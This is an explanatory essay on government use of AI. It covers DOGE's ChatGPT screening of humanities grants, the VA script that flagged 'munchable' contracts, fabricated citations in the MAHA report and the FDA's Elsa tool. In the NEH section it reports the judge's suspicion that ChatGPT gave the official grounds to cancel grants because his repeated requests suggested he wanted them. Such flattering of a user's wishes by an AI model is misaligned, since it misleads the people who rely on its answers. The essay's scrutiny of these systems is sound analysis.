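Holmes made 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Two of them call for officials to state in every budget proposal whether it needs a change in the law, and to attach any legal advice on that question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers the budget reforms complete. These reforms would have made it much harder to keep Mason's and Jordan's warnings from reaching Cabinet.

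Holmes also recommended publishing the rules behind automated decisions for independent experts to examine, and asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. Progress on these recommendations has been slower. In November 2026, the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research group, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. It cited a tool that determines how much home care older Australians receive. The tool often underestimated their needs, and assessment staff could not correct its results, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. In September, Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, had introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a decision is automated, explain its basis and guarantee a right to review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

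## Chatbots that sorted research grants and hospital contracts, 2025

Robodebt applied a simple rule, so anyone who knew the rule could predict the result for a given person's pay. In March 2025, officials at the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began sorting grants and contracts with LLMs, whose answers depend on how the model interprets the prompt. President Trump had created DOGE in January to cut costs, and Elon Musk ran it at the time. DOGE also built an AI tool for cutting regulations.

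On 26 February, Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants in consultation with DOGE. Agencies were to end or change these to save money or advance his policies, as far as the law allowed. One DOGE team then put descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an engineer wrote a script that used an OpenAI model to identify contracts the department could do without.

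### What the humanities endowment's experts had judged

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a small federal agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and research in subjects such as history and philosophy. Judge Colleen McMahon used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what happened there in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Her 143-page ruling of 7 May 2026 decided two lawsuits, one brought by three scholarly associations and the other by the Authors Guild and seven grant holders.

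An application to the NEH normally goes to a panel of reviewers, then to the agency's staff, then to a council of private citizens whom the president appoints for their knowledge of or commitment to the humanities. The chair makes the final decision. Adam Wolfson, who has worked at the agency for about twenty years, testified that chairs followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. He could remember the NEH ending only a couple of grants early, and in the examples he recalled, the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

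These experts had judged whether a project was good scholarship, but in early 2025 the staff had to assess grants on political grounds. In January, Trump had ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination and treat them fairly. His orders also covered environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. NEH staff went through every grant since January 2021 and rated its connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable) so that the agency could find grants to cancel. The political criterion was therefore in use before DOGE arrived, but the people applying it worked at the agency and could look up the applications.

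Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were political appointees in their twenties with no experience of government or awarding grants. Fox had come from an investment firm and Cavanaugh had co-founded technology start-ups, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. Before the meeting, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted these labels were subjective. One of the "craziest" grants funded a virtual-reality tour of Mesa Verde National Park with Native American guides.

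### A political criterion inside a prompt

Wolfson sent the two men the staff's ratings the next day. Fox then went through the grants that staff had marked "N/A", hoping, he testified, to find more to terminate. He submitted each grant's short description to ChatGPT with the same prompt, which began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt told the model to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and to "Begin with ‘Yes.’ or ‘No.’ followed by a brief explanation." The spreadsheet column that McMahon cites for these exchanges runs to row 1,163, so Fox seems to have asked the question more than a thousand times.

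The prompt's wording made "yes" very likely. "At all" meant that even the slightest connection counted, and "relate to" covers projects that promote DEI, attack it, or merely concern people whom a DEI programme might serve. Part of Trump's order was much narrower, referring to recipients the government had funded to provide or advance DEI programmes. The prompt also did not allow the answers "partly" or "the description is too short to tell".

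Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. A definition would have changed many of the answers. A history of Black newspapers has nothing to do with DEI if the term means programmes that give certain groups preferential treatment, but a large part of American history relates to DEI if it means any attention to those groups. Without a definition, ChatGPT could apply a different meaning to each grant.

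Fox also asked for a factual answer to a question that was partly about values. If an official announces that the government will no longer fund a certain kind of project, people can dispute the rule or argue that their project falls outside it. When the same rule is in a prompt, the result looks like a fact about the grant. Someone who sees only "Yes" and a short reason cannot tell how much of the answer came from the words "at all". In the solvent example, the word "proven" had a similar effect on the aide's summary, though it left evidence out, while Fox's wording brought grants in.

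### Three answers

The table shows three of the projects that ChatGPT linked to DEI and the reason it gave for each. Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, gave his opinion of two of the projects under oath.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for "Yes" | What a person concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A history of how plastics companies persuaded cities to change their building and waste rules | The project "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials", followed by "#DEI" | McMahon: it is about industrial policy and local regulation |
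| A method for digitising old books with movable paper flaps, from a medical history library | "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" | McDonald: the reason "mischaracterizes the grant" |
| Digital copies of mid-century African-American newspapers from California | "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices" | McDonald: not DEI |

The answer about plastics is wrong. ChatGPT summarised the project and added a hashtag without naming any connection to DEI. The answer was also 178 characters, over Fox's limit of 120. In the answer about flap books, the model seems to have treated a gap in digital technique as the exclusion of a group of people.

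The newspapers are a harder case because ChatGPT's answer was correct under a broad definition of DEI. A better model would probably have avoided the mistakes about plastics and flap books, but it might well have answered yes to the newspapers again. The fault lies with the criterion, since the law governing the NEH directs it to support work on the culture of minority communities. ChatGPT's "yes" marked the project for cancellation for doing something Congress had asked for.

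Other answers raised the same problem. ChatGPT linked a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs to DEI, although US administrations of both parties have condemned that persecution. It also flagged an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union because the book explored "Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR", as quoted by IBTimes UK.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT gave Fox grounds to cancel grants because his repeated requests suggested he wanted them. This is plausible, since language models often lean towards what a user seems to want. But the answers alone can't establish it, because a model without that tendency could have given many of the same answers to such a loose question.

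### From the list to the letters

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in one list, with a "Yes" or "No" for each grant and a column headed "DEI Rationale". He gave the list to McDonald without telling him where the rationales came from. McDonald testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

McDonald did not oppose cuts in general, and testified that the aim was to "start afresh" after the Biden years. But on 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the rationale for it made clear that it had no DEI component, though he conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. The day before the email, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted under oath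 that the White House had applied no pressure and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald.

Fox sent most of the termination letters on 2 April from an email account outside the NEH. DOGE staff had drafted them and typed McDonald's name at the bottom. The two men had listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

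If those figures are right, DOGE cancelled about 97% of the grants, so ChatGPT's answers can't have had much effect on which grants survived. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh eventually made clear that they wanted to cut any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI. DOGE therefore seems to have used ChatGPT more to justify cancellations than to choose them. Those justifications still mattered because they gave DOGE an argument for cancelling grants that the NEH's own staff had cleared.

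The recipients did not learn these reasons, so they could not rebut them. The standard letter did not mention DEI. It claimed that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether anyone was complying. Katalin Balog, a philosopher who was writing a book on the mind and consciousness, had a $60,000 fellowship that she says required her to take leave from teaching. She lost the rest of the money in April, about three months into the one-year grant.

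### Why the court held the government responsible

The use of ChatGPT became public only because of the lawsuits. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them showed DOGE's role, the criteria or any use of AI. After McMahon ordered it to search properly, it produced about 3,700 more. The record may still be incomplete. The plaintiffs alleged that Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had conducted official business on the messaging app Signal without keeping the messages, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. McDonald testified that he had set his messages to delete themselves after "a matter of days".

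Government lawyers defended the cuts as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. They also argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, not the government. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The argument reminded her of a Flip Wilson character who excused her behaviour by saying "The devil made me do it", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

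The facts support her. Fox chose the tool, wrote the question, decided which grants to ask about and copied the answers into his list. When McDonald tried to discard the worst of them, Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The government's lawyers fairly pointed out that Fox may never have meant to classify Soviet Jewish fiction as DEI, but he adopted that classification when he used it. If a junior clerk had sorted the grants on Fox's instructions, nobody would have doubted that the government was responsible for the result. A different rule for software would reward officials for writing vague prompts, because they could blame the model for whatever they left unspecified.

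McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. She held that it had violated the First Amendment by discriminating against the grant holders' viewpoints, and that it had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no legal power over the grants, because Congress had given that power to the NEH's chair. This last ground has nothing to do with AI and would have applied even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application carefully.

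McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary and capricious, though that might seem the most natural objection when the stated reason is a summary and a hashtag. Recent Supreme Court emergency orders suggest that some Administrative Procedure Act challenges to cancelled grants belong in a separate court for claims against the government. The plaintiffs had won on other grounds, so she left the question open. The ruling therefore does not establish how good a chatbot's reasons must be to satisfy the duty of reasoned decision-making.

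It also does not prevent a new administration from changing what the NEH pays for. According to IBTimes UK, McMahon accepted that a new government may pursue its own funding priorities, but not suppress ideas it dislikes. The NEH could, for example, openly invite more applications on the Revolutionary War, provided it stayed within the purposes Congress set. That would be an open policy choice, as described in the solvent example.

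McMahon permanently barred the administration from terminating the grants and ordered it to withdraw the letters, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. On the evening of the ruling, WTOP News reported that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The appeal listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse doesn't show whether the government has challenged the 2026 ruling, because the scholarly associations brought that appeal in August 2025, after McMahon dismissed some of their claims.

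The Supreme Court may consider the First Amendment question in a separate case, *Trump v. Thakur*, about grants to University of California researchers. The administration has asked the Court to hear it, according to a November tabloid report, RadarOnline's *Trump and Pete Hegseth Dealt Supreme Court Blow* (2026). The administration argues that the First Amendment doesn't require taxpayers to keep paying for research whose viewpoints elected officials reject. An appeals court had already found that the amendment probably does limit the cancellation of grants on those grounds.

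### Lists at the National Science Foundation

The University of California case also involves the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. The available evidence doesn't establish that DOGE used a chatbot there too.

FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes messages from April and May 2025 that Democracy Forward obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Most of them concern Zachary Terrell, who worked with DOGE at the NSF. On 19 May he wrote that the White House "just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated". The government redacted the list. Terrell also used a list from the office of Florida's governor, and seems to have recommended ending grants from programmes that Congress had required the NSF to run.

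At least three parties therefore flagged awards, namely Terrell, the White House and the Florida governor's office. Terrell's message shows one person passing a list to another, but it doesn't show whether someone compiled that list by hand, with a keyword search or with a chatbot. "Misinformation related" is about as vague as "relate at all to DEI", so people can evidently apply a loose political criterion without software.

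The messages seem at odds with what Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July, that the White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding" at the NSF. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, accused him of trying to mislead Congress, and Dan McGrath of Democracy Forward said the records appeared to contradict him. A White House spokesperson replied that Kratsios was speaking only for his own office, and that DOGE had given agencies guidance on "retrospective, one-time grants". Choosing new proposals is different from cancelling old awards, but a listener could easily have taken Kratsios's answer to cover both.

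It is also unclear what the NSF's programme officers could do. These scientists organise peer review and recommend which proposals to fund, so they are well placed to notice when someone has misunderstood a project. To object, they would need to see the criterion and have someone willing to listen. Terrell wrote of grants that "should be terminated", but his message doesn't show whether any programme officer had a chance to disagree.

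### The "munchable" contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans, and has about 76,000 contracts with private companies. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded the e-commerce company Gumroad, started work there for DOGE on 17 March 2025. He had no experience of health care or government and no formal training in AI. By his second day, he had used AI to help write the first version of a script that labelled unnecessary contracts "MUNCHABLE".

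ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and the contracts it had flagged and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all said the script was flawed. In a companion article, ProPublica went through the prompt section by section.

The script ran each contract through the model twice, first to extract details such as its number and total value, then to judge whether it was "munchable". Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which contain little more than a summary. Other OpenAI models could process over 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

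The prompt's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to flag services that VA staff could easily take over. They also included flagging DEI, again without a definition, although the model flagged very few contracts for DEI. The prompt contained no explanation of how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. The model had to classify equipment as "critical" and prices as "reasonable" without criteria for either, or information about what the government normally pays.

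A hospital depends on many services that no patient sees, and an instruction to protect "direct patient care" can leave them out, even if it seems sensible. The model flagged internet connections because they were "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged a contract for work it described as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing". In both cases it followed its instructions, so a more powerful model might have made the same recommendations.

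The model flagged more than 500 contracts under the rule about work that staff could take over, but the VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut around 80,000 jobs. Lavingia accepted that outside companies might be better placed to do some of the work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, objected that the prompt seemed to assume that contracts are inherently wasteful.

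For one contract, the script had recorded every field as "not found". The model still labelled the contract munchable, citing a lack of evidence of clinical work and "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract actually paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had treated missing information as a reason to cancel, much as Robodebt treated a missing payslip as a reason to send a bill.

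Lavingia and his colleagues also revised the prompt to correct earlier mistakes, but ProPublica found that these revisions dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought that someone at DOGE had probably complained that a previous version was "not being aggressive enough". Suppose that 10 of 100 contracts are wasteful, and that the first version of a prompt flags 6 of them along with 5 useful ones. Someone who checks only for missed wasteful contracts may revise the prompt until it flags 9 of them, without noticing that it now also flags 20 useful ones.

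### The $34 million contracts

The model assigned a value of $34 million to each of about 1,100 contracts, some of which were worth as little as $35,000. At that value, the contracts would have cost more than $37 billion in total. ProPublica describes the amounts as hallucinated, but some wrong values in the script's output came from irrelevant numbers on the page or outdated versions of contracts. So many identical values suggest a single recurring cause, and anyone who sorted the column by size could have noticed them.

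The mistake was also avoidable, because a short program could have looked up the correct amounts in USASpending, a public database, without using a language model. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

### Human review and the 255-character replies

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said that in the ranking he gave to VA employees, he "put munchable at the top and then the others below". The list therefore had two groups and did not separate contracts that were almost certainly wasteful from doubtful ones.

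His main defence is that people made the decisions. He said the VA terminated no contracts "without human review", and that he would never recommend following his code blindly. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

The known figures give this defence some support. By June 2025 the VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in total. Even if all of them had been on Lavingia's list, the department would have kept at least 70% of the contracts that the script flagged. ProPublica could match only about two dozen cancelled contracts to the list, but the real number may be higher because the VA had released few details. The matched contracts included one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research and one for a tool to improve nursing care. The VA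 might have cancelled them even without the script, since others at DOGE were also looking for savings.

Whether human review works depends on what reviewers see and how much time they have. Some VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't find out who made the final decisions. Automation bias may also lead reviewers to defer to a label already on the list. But a contracting officer who opened the ceiling-lift contract would probably have seen the mistake within a minute.

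ProPublica also found evidence of hasty reviews before Lavingia arrived, when DOGE was already identifying VA contracts to cancel. An internal email from that period limited staff to one sentence of no more than 255 characters to defend a contract, and one employee recalled having only a few hours to justify keeping a service. Neither limit was part of the script, and ProPublica does not report whether staff worked under similar limits when they reviewed Lavingia's list.

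For the ceiling-lift contract, about 190 characters are enough to explain that staff use the lifts to move patients and must keep them safe. A scientist would struggle to explain within the 255-character limit why a research project will fail without one particular blood analysis. The limit therefore favours contracts whose purpose an outsider can grasp at once, and so does a prompt that protects only direct patient care.

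### Who set the criterion and who had to answer it

At both agencies, the president set the general aim, and a newcomer with no background in the subject turned it into an instruction for a model. Fox took a term from Trump's orders and left ChatGPT to define it. Lavingia and his DOGE colleagues wrote their own, more detailed criteria, but left the most important phrases almost as undefined. The experts who had reviewed the humanities grants did not help write Fox's prompt, and at the VA, Lavingia finished his first version before he had time to learn how the department cares for veterans.

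Lavingia was much more open about his criteria than Fox, whose prompt was unknown even to the acting chairman named on the letters. In late March 2025 Lavingia published a version of his script on the code-sharing site GitHub, and he says Musk approved this. Contractors wrote to ask him why the script might target them. DOGE dismissed him after he gave a magazine interview about his work. He still defends publishing the script because it lets people see how officials are choosing what to cut.

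The two agencies also differed in who could reject the output. At the VA, the list went to employees who could, at least in principle, read the whole contract and decide to keep it. At the NEH, McDonald objected to weak rationales, but two DOGE officials overruled him. The grant holders then had to sue, and the ruling came 13 months after the letters.

In both cases, flagging a project took far less work than defending it. Fox could produce a reason for cancelling a grant in seconds, although panels, staff and a council had all assessed it before the award. Robodebt had similarly moved work from officials to claimants. An agency could reverse this by keeping every grant or contract unless someone who had read it in full recommended cancellation. The model would still have made the same mistake about the ceiling lifts, but an official would have had to find a better reason to cancel before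 anyone at the hospital needed to write a defence.

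## AI tools in the US health department: the MAHA report and the FDA's Elsa

The public learned of Justin Fox's ChatGPT prompt only because grant holders sued. The errors in the MAHA report on children's health were easier to find, because the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the White House published them in its footnotes. Four days after reporters exposed those errors, the FDA, which is part of HHS, gave all its staff a language model called Elsa. Most of what Elsa produces stays inside the agency, so outsiders can't check its citations.

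### Studies that nobody wrote

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a political appointee, led the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission, a group of Cabinet officials and scientific leaders in government. On 22 May 2025 the commission published a 73-page report on why so many American children have chronic diseases. Its members blamed chemicals, poor food, screens and too much medicine, and called their work "a clear, evidence-based foundation" for new policies.

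It is less clear who drafted the text. The Washington Post reported that political staff with little scientific expertise wrote it, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration hands political appointees sweeping authority over federal science*. Calley Means, a senior adviser to Kennedy, played a key role in coordinating it, according to ABC7's *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies*.

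A week after the MAHA report came out, two reporters for the non-profit news site NOTUS tried to look up its sources and found that seven did not seem to exist, as they reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. One was a paper on adolescents' mental health in the journal JAMA Pediatrics, with the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes listed as first author. Keyes studies the subject, but she said that neither she nor her colleagues had written the paper. The link in the footnote was dead, and the issue it named contained no such article. Harold Farber, a lung specialist, denied writing a paper on asthma drugs attributed to him or ever working with his supposed co-authors. Robert Findling's university said he had not written a paper on drug advertising that carried his name. The publisher of the journal Pediatrics told the news agency AFP that it had not published a fourth paper,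 on ADHD drugs, according to International Business Times' *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*.

*How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) divides the seven differently, into four invented titles and three real articles that the commission misdescribed. Both accounts agree on the four papers above.

The commission also misdescribed other research. To show that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, it cited a review that had compared antidepressants only with each other and with a placebo. Joanne McKenzie, a statistician who worked on the review, said it had not covered therapy. The commission also cited Mariana Figueiro's study of college students as evidence about children and named the wrong journal. In another footnote, it reported an eightfold rise in antipsychotic prescriptions from 1995 to 2005 (a 700% increase)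 as an 800% increase from 1993 to 2009. These mistakes take longer to catch than missing papers because a reader has to open the study and compare it with the claim.

### The evidence that someone used AI

Some web links in the MAHA report's footnotes contained the string "oaicite", which ChatGPT users have found in text they copied from the program. *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald, called the string a definitive sign of AI use. It is very good evidence that someone pasted ChatGPT's output into those footnotes, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT invented the missing papers or wrote any of the text. At least one of the links containing the string was for an ordinary New York Times guide to baby formula.

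The evidence that AI invented the papers comes from the kinds of errors in the citations. A language model that writes a reference piece by piece tends to combine a real specialist, a suitable journal and a plausible title, because these often occur together. One footnote credited Barros, Silver and Stein with a 2011 article in an economics journal about school recess and student outcomes. The three had written about recess, but in Pediatrics in 2009, under a different title. A person might copy the wrong year but would be unlikely to make up a title, a journal and page numbers. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, called the non-existent articles a hallmark of AI-generated citations. The errors strongly suggest, but don't prove, that ChatGPT or a similar program fabricated the papers.

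Officials did not settle whether AI was used in the report. Tuquero reported that Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, referred a question about AI to HHS, while HHS referred AFP's questions about the report to the White House. Nobody has published a prompt either. A prompt would be useful to see because Etzioni said models are especially likely to make up references when a user asks them to support a specific point. A request for "studies on asthma prescribing" and a request for "studies showing that doctors overprescribe asthma drugs" could lead to very different footnotes.

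### "Formatting issues"

Leavitt blamed "formatting issues", and HHS said that correcting "minor citation and formatting errors" left the substance unchanged. That fairly describes the dead links, and seven sources are only 1.3% of the 522 footnotes. But citing a paper that doesn't exist is not a formatting error, and some claims changed along with their sources. The table combines examples from Tuquero and NOTUS.

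| Original claim | Original source | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | Non-existent paper attributed to Keyes | A real report by the health research group KFF, giving 21% and 17% |
| Advertising for antidepressants led to "inappropriate parental requests" | Two non-existent papers on drug advertising | A weaker claim about psychiatric drugs, with a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
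| Doctors overprescribe drugs in 25–40% of mild asthma cases | Non-existent paper attributed to Farber | No figures, and a real study by Farber |
| Therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs for children | McKenzie's review, which did not cover therapy | A review by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, which covered only adults |

The figures for anxiety and depression were roughly right, so an expert who checked only whether they were plausible would have had no reason to look up the source. The corrected report removed the numbers from the asthma claim, but the claim still had weak support. It generalised from Farber's study, which used data from 2011 to 2015 on one Medicaid programme in Texas, although he had already warned reporters that this would take "a tremendous leap of faith". Cuijpers said that his review was "not usable in adolescents" and that there was no evidence that therapy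 works better than antidepressants at that age.

In these examples, officials kept the claim, sometimes in a weaker form, and found another source for it. A scientific assessment should start with the evidence and draw its claims from that. The corrections don't prove that the drafters originally chose their claims first and looked for sources afterwards, since anyone correcting a citation starts from the claim it supports. But the original claims can't have been based on sources that don't exist.

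NOTUS counted at least 18 changed citations after its first article. Officials had marked some earlier corrections in the footnotes, but on 29 May they deleted those notes and stopped marking changes. David Michaels, an epidemiologist, pointed out that scientific journals routinely tell readers when they correct a paper.

Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, said that the report "should be junked". Readers couldn't tell which of its several hundred other footnotes were sound without checking each one, so his judgement may be less harsh than it seems. A misdescribed study resembles the edited finding in the solvent example, because readers believe that McKenzie or Figueiro concluded something she did not. But here anyone could compare the claim with the original, and reporters did so within a week.

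### Elsa's launch and the six-minute review

On 2 June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a language model that reads, writes and summarises, for all employees, from scientific reviewers to inspectors. The agency said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code. It said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial plans and to choose urgent targets for inspection. The model was not trained on data that companies had submitted.

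The leadership mainly wanted speed. Reviewers may have to examine up to 500,000 pages for an approval decision, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *FDA To Use AI In Drug Approvals To 'Radically Increase Efficiency'*. Commissioner Marty Makary, a political appointee, said a reviewer had told him that two to three days of work "now takes six minutes".

With eight-hour days, that would make Elsa 160 to 240 times faster. But this is one person's account of an unnamed task, and Makary did not say whether the six minutes included checking the result. If Elsa produced a summary with 40 factual statements and a reviewer needed five minutes to check each against the original, the check would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The reviewer would still finish almost five times faster than in two days, a large gain, but most of the claimed speedup would come from leaving out the check.

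### What the staff found

For *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, Al-Faruque (2025) interviewed several officials in the tool's first days. One reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them and compared the reports with international standards. The reviewer then checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. Two senior officials had less success with questions about the agency itself. Elsa's answers named Robert Califf as commissioner, although he had left, because the model's information ended in April 2024. They also described vaccines as safe and effective and noted that Kennedy's statements about them conflicted with the scientific consensus. One of the officials doubted that the administration would like this.

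In July, CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees. Three found Elsa helpful for tasks like meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies, according to Gizmodo. One employee said "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", as quoted in Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025).

In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer also described Elsa citing FDA guidance for industry that did not exist. The quotations were believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for the document. The reviewer stopped using Elsa to draft company letters that cite such guidance. The mistake could have caused trouble, because a company may redesign a study to comply with such a letter.

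HHS replied that CNN had taken its information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. The department had a point about the sample, since a handful of anonymous interviews can't show how often Elsa fails. But an HHS spokesperson also told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate", and Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, conceded that Elsa was no different from many other models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Both sides therefore agreed that fabrication happened but disagreed about how common it was.

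Makary told CNN that he had not heard these specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. He also said that most staff used it for its "organization abilities", including finding studies and summarising meetings. This is a much more modest description than the agency gave at the launch. Even finding studies is risky, though, because a language model without access to the literature can easily fabricate a source.

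The leadership also gave an assurance that people check the results. Elsa carried a notice that users should verify its answers, and Walsh said that so many people handle work at the FDA that there was "not really a chance" of an unreviewed mistake getting out. Several layers of review help if someone in at least one of them opens the sources. The name of the file on the White House site suggests that officials updated the MAHA report repeatedly between 24 and 27 May, but it still cited all seven missing sources on 29 May.

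### How retrieval works, and what it can't prevent

The reviewer who liked Elsa had given it documents to work from. Walsh told a conference in June 2025 that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff use it on documents, because it has to cite them. He later clarified this applied only to document libraries, and that Elsa could otherwise hallucinate like any other model, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025).

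The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. In a typical system, software splits the documents into short passages and stores a list of numbers for each that roughly represents its meaning. When a reviewer asks a question, the software converts it into numbers the same way, selects the passages whose numbers match most closely and adds those passages to the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on the passages and cites them.

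This makes invented sources much rarer, and a program can block almost all of them by checking that each cited document is in the library. That check can't show whether the document supports the sentence. A citation to Figueiro's real study would have passed, although she had studied students and the claim was about children. The search can also miss relevant material. If a reviewer asks about liver injury, it may overlook a table that lists only enzyme levels. Walsh's claim therefore holds, at most, for invented sources.

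### How a summary can change a review

Suppose a company tests a drug on 300 people for 12 weeks, excluding anyone who already has liver disease, and no participant suffers liver injury. A reviewer who reads the full report would probably consider a warning for patients with liver disease. If she reads only the accurate summary "no liver injury in 300 patients", she may not think of it. The Plan B dispute centered on a similar detail, the small number of younger girls in the main study.

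Suppose the summary also cites an invented second trial in which none of 2,000 patients suffered liver injury. If researchers see no cases among *n* patients, the true risk could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the first trial's 300 patients, this limit is 1%, or 1,000 injuries if 100,000 people take the drug. Adding the invented trial raises *n* to 2,300 and lowers the limit to 0.13%, or about 130 injuries. The reviewer would have thought the drug fairly safe in either case, but the invented trial makes her much more certain, and she may no longer ask the company for a larger trial.

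The MAHA report cited a fact sheet on ultra-processed foods by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, but credited it to two government departments. According to CSPI, the commission also left out a federal dietary advisory committee's finding that the evidence was not consistent enough for strong conclusions. Nobody has established whether a person or an AI tool left it out.

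At a conference in 2026, Steven Musser, a senior FDA food official, described a further weakness of using AI to summarise many studies. An AI summary may list 100 papers that found a substance dangerous and three that did not, without any assessment of their quality. A toxicologist would want to know whether the three were the only large, well-controlled studies. The law firm Skadden added in its summary of the conference that AI answers can vary from one query to the next.

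### From uploaded files to the agency's own data

The first version of Elsa could use only its training and the material staff gave it. It had no direct access to agency files, and a limit on text length kept it from processing large documents. On 6 May 2026 the FDA (2026) announced Elsa 4.0 and a platform called HALO, which combines more than 40 separate sources of applications and other submissions. The agency began connecting the two so that staff could search this data without uploading files.

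Elsa 4.0 can also draft documents, analyse data, draw charts and search the web through a secured feature. Athni (2026) reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that the FDA had meanwhile replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. The complaints and praise from 2025 may therefore not apply to the current tool.

Connecting Elsa to the data could save a lot of time. Officials at the 2026 conference said staff used to spend about half their working time gathering information from guidance, past decisions and submissions. For example, someone reviewing an implant might need earlier applications, clearances for similar devices, trial results and reports of failures, which used to be stored in different systems.

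A reviewer who gathers the files herself knows what she has read. Suppose 12 reports are relevant to a safety question and Elsa finds 10. She can confirm that all 10 citations are correct and still not know about the other two. To find them, she would have to do the search herself, which Elsa was supposed to spare her. The FDA uses a standard called Model Context Protocol to connect the model to its databases and keep a record of what it retrieved. This should help staff trace a mistake once they suspect one, but the record doesn't list the relevant documents that Elsa missed.

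Athni also worries that a mistake could spread through the review process when many people use the same platform, and that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence will get worse at spotting errors. That loss of skill would take years to show. Skadden raised a legal problem, since the FDA may not use one company's confidential application to judge another's, and HALO holds both. Officials said that the FDA does not train models further on companies' confidential data and that Model Context Protocol lets staff trace what the model retrieved. Tracing could help expose a breach only after it happened.

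Custom agents, another new feature, would allow more central control over what reviewers see. A custom agent is usually a model with a standing instruction. If a manager or an appointee's office wrote an instruction to list "side effects the drug probably caused", it would have the same effect as the word "proven" in the solvent example, but in every review that used the agent. There is no public evidence that anyone at the FDA has done this.

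### No published error rate

In its May 2026 announcement, the FDA claimed that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". It published no figures to support this, and it is hard to believe that experts verify all of these for a tool that about 6,000 employees were already using each week in June 2025.

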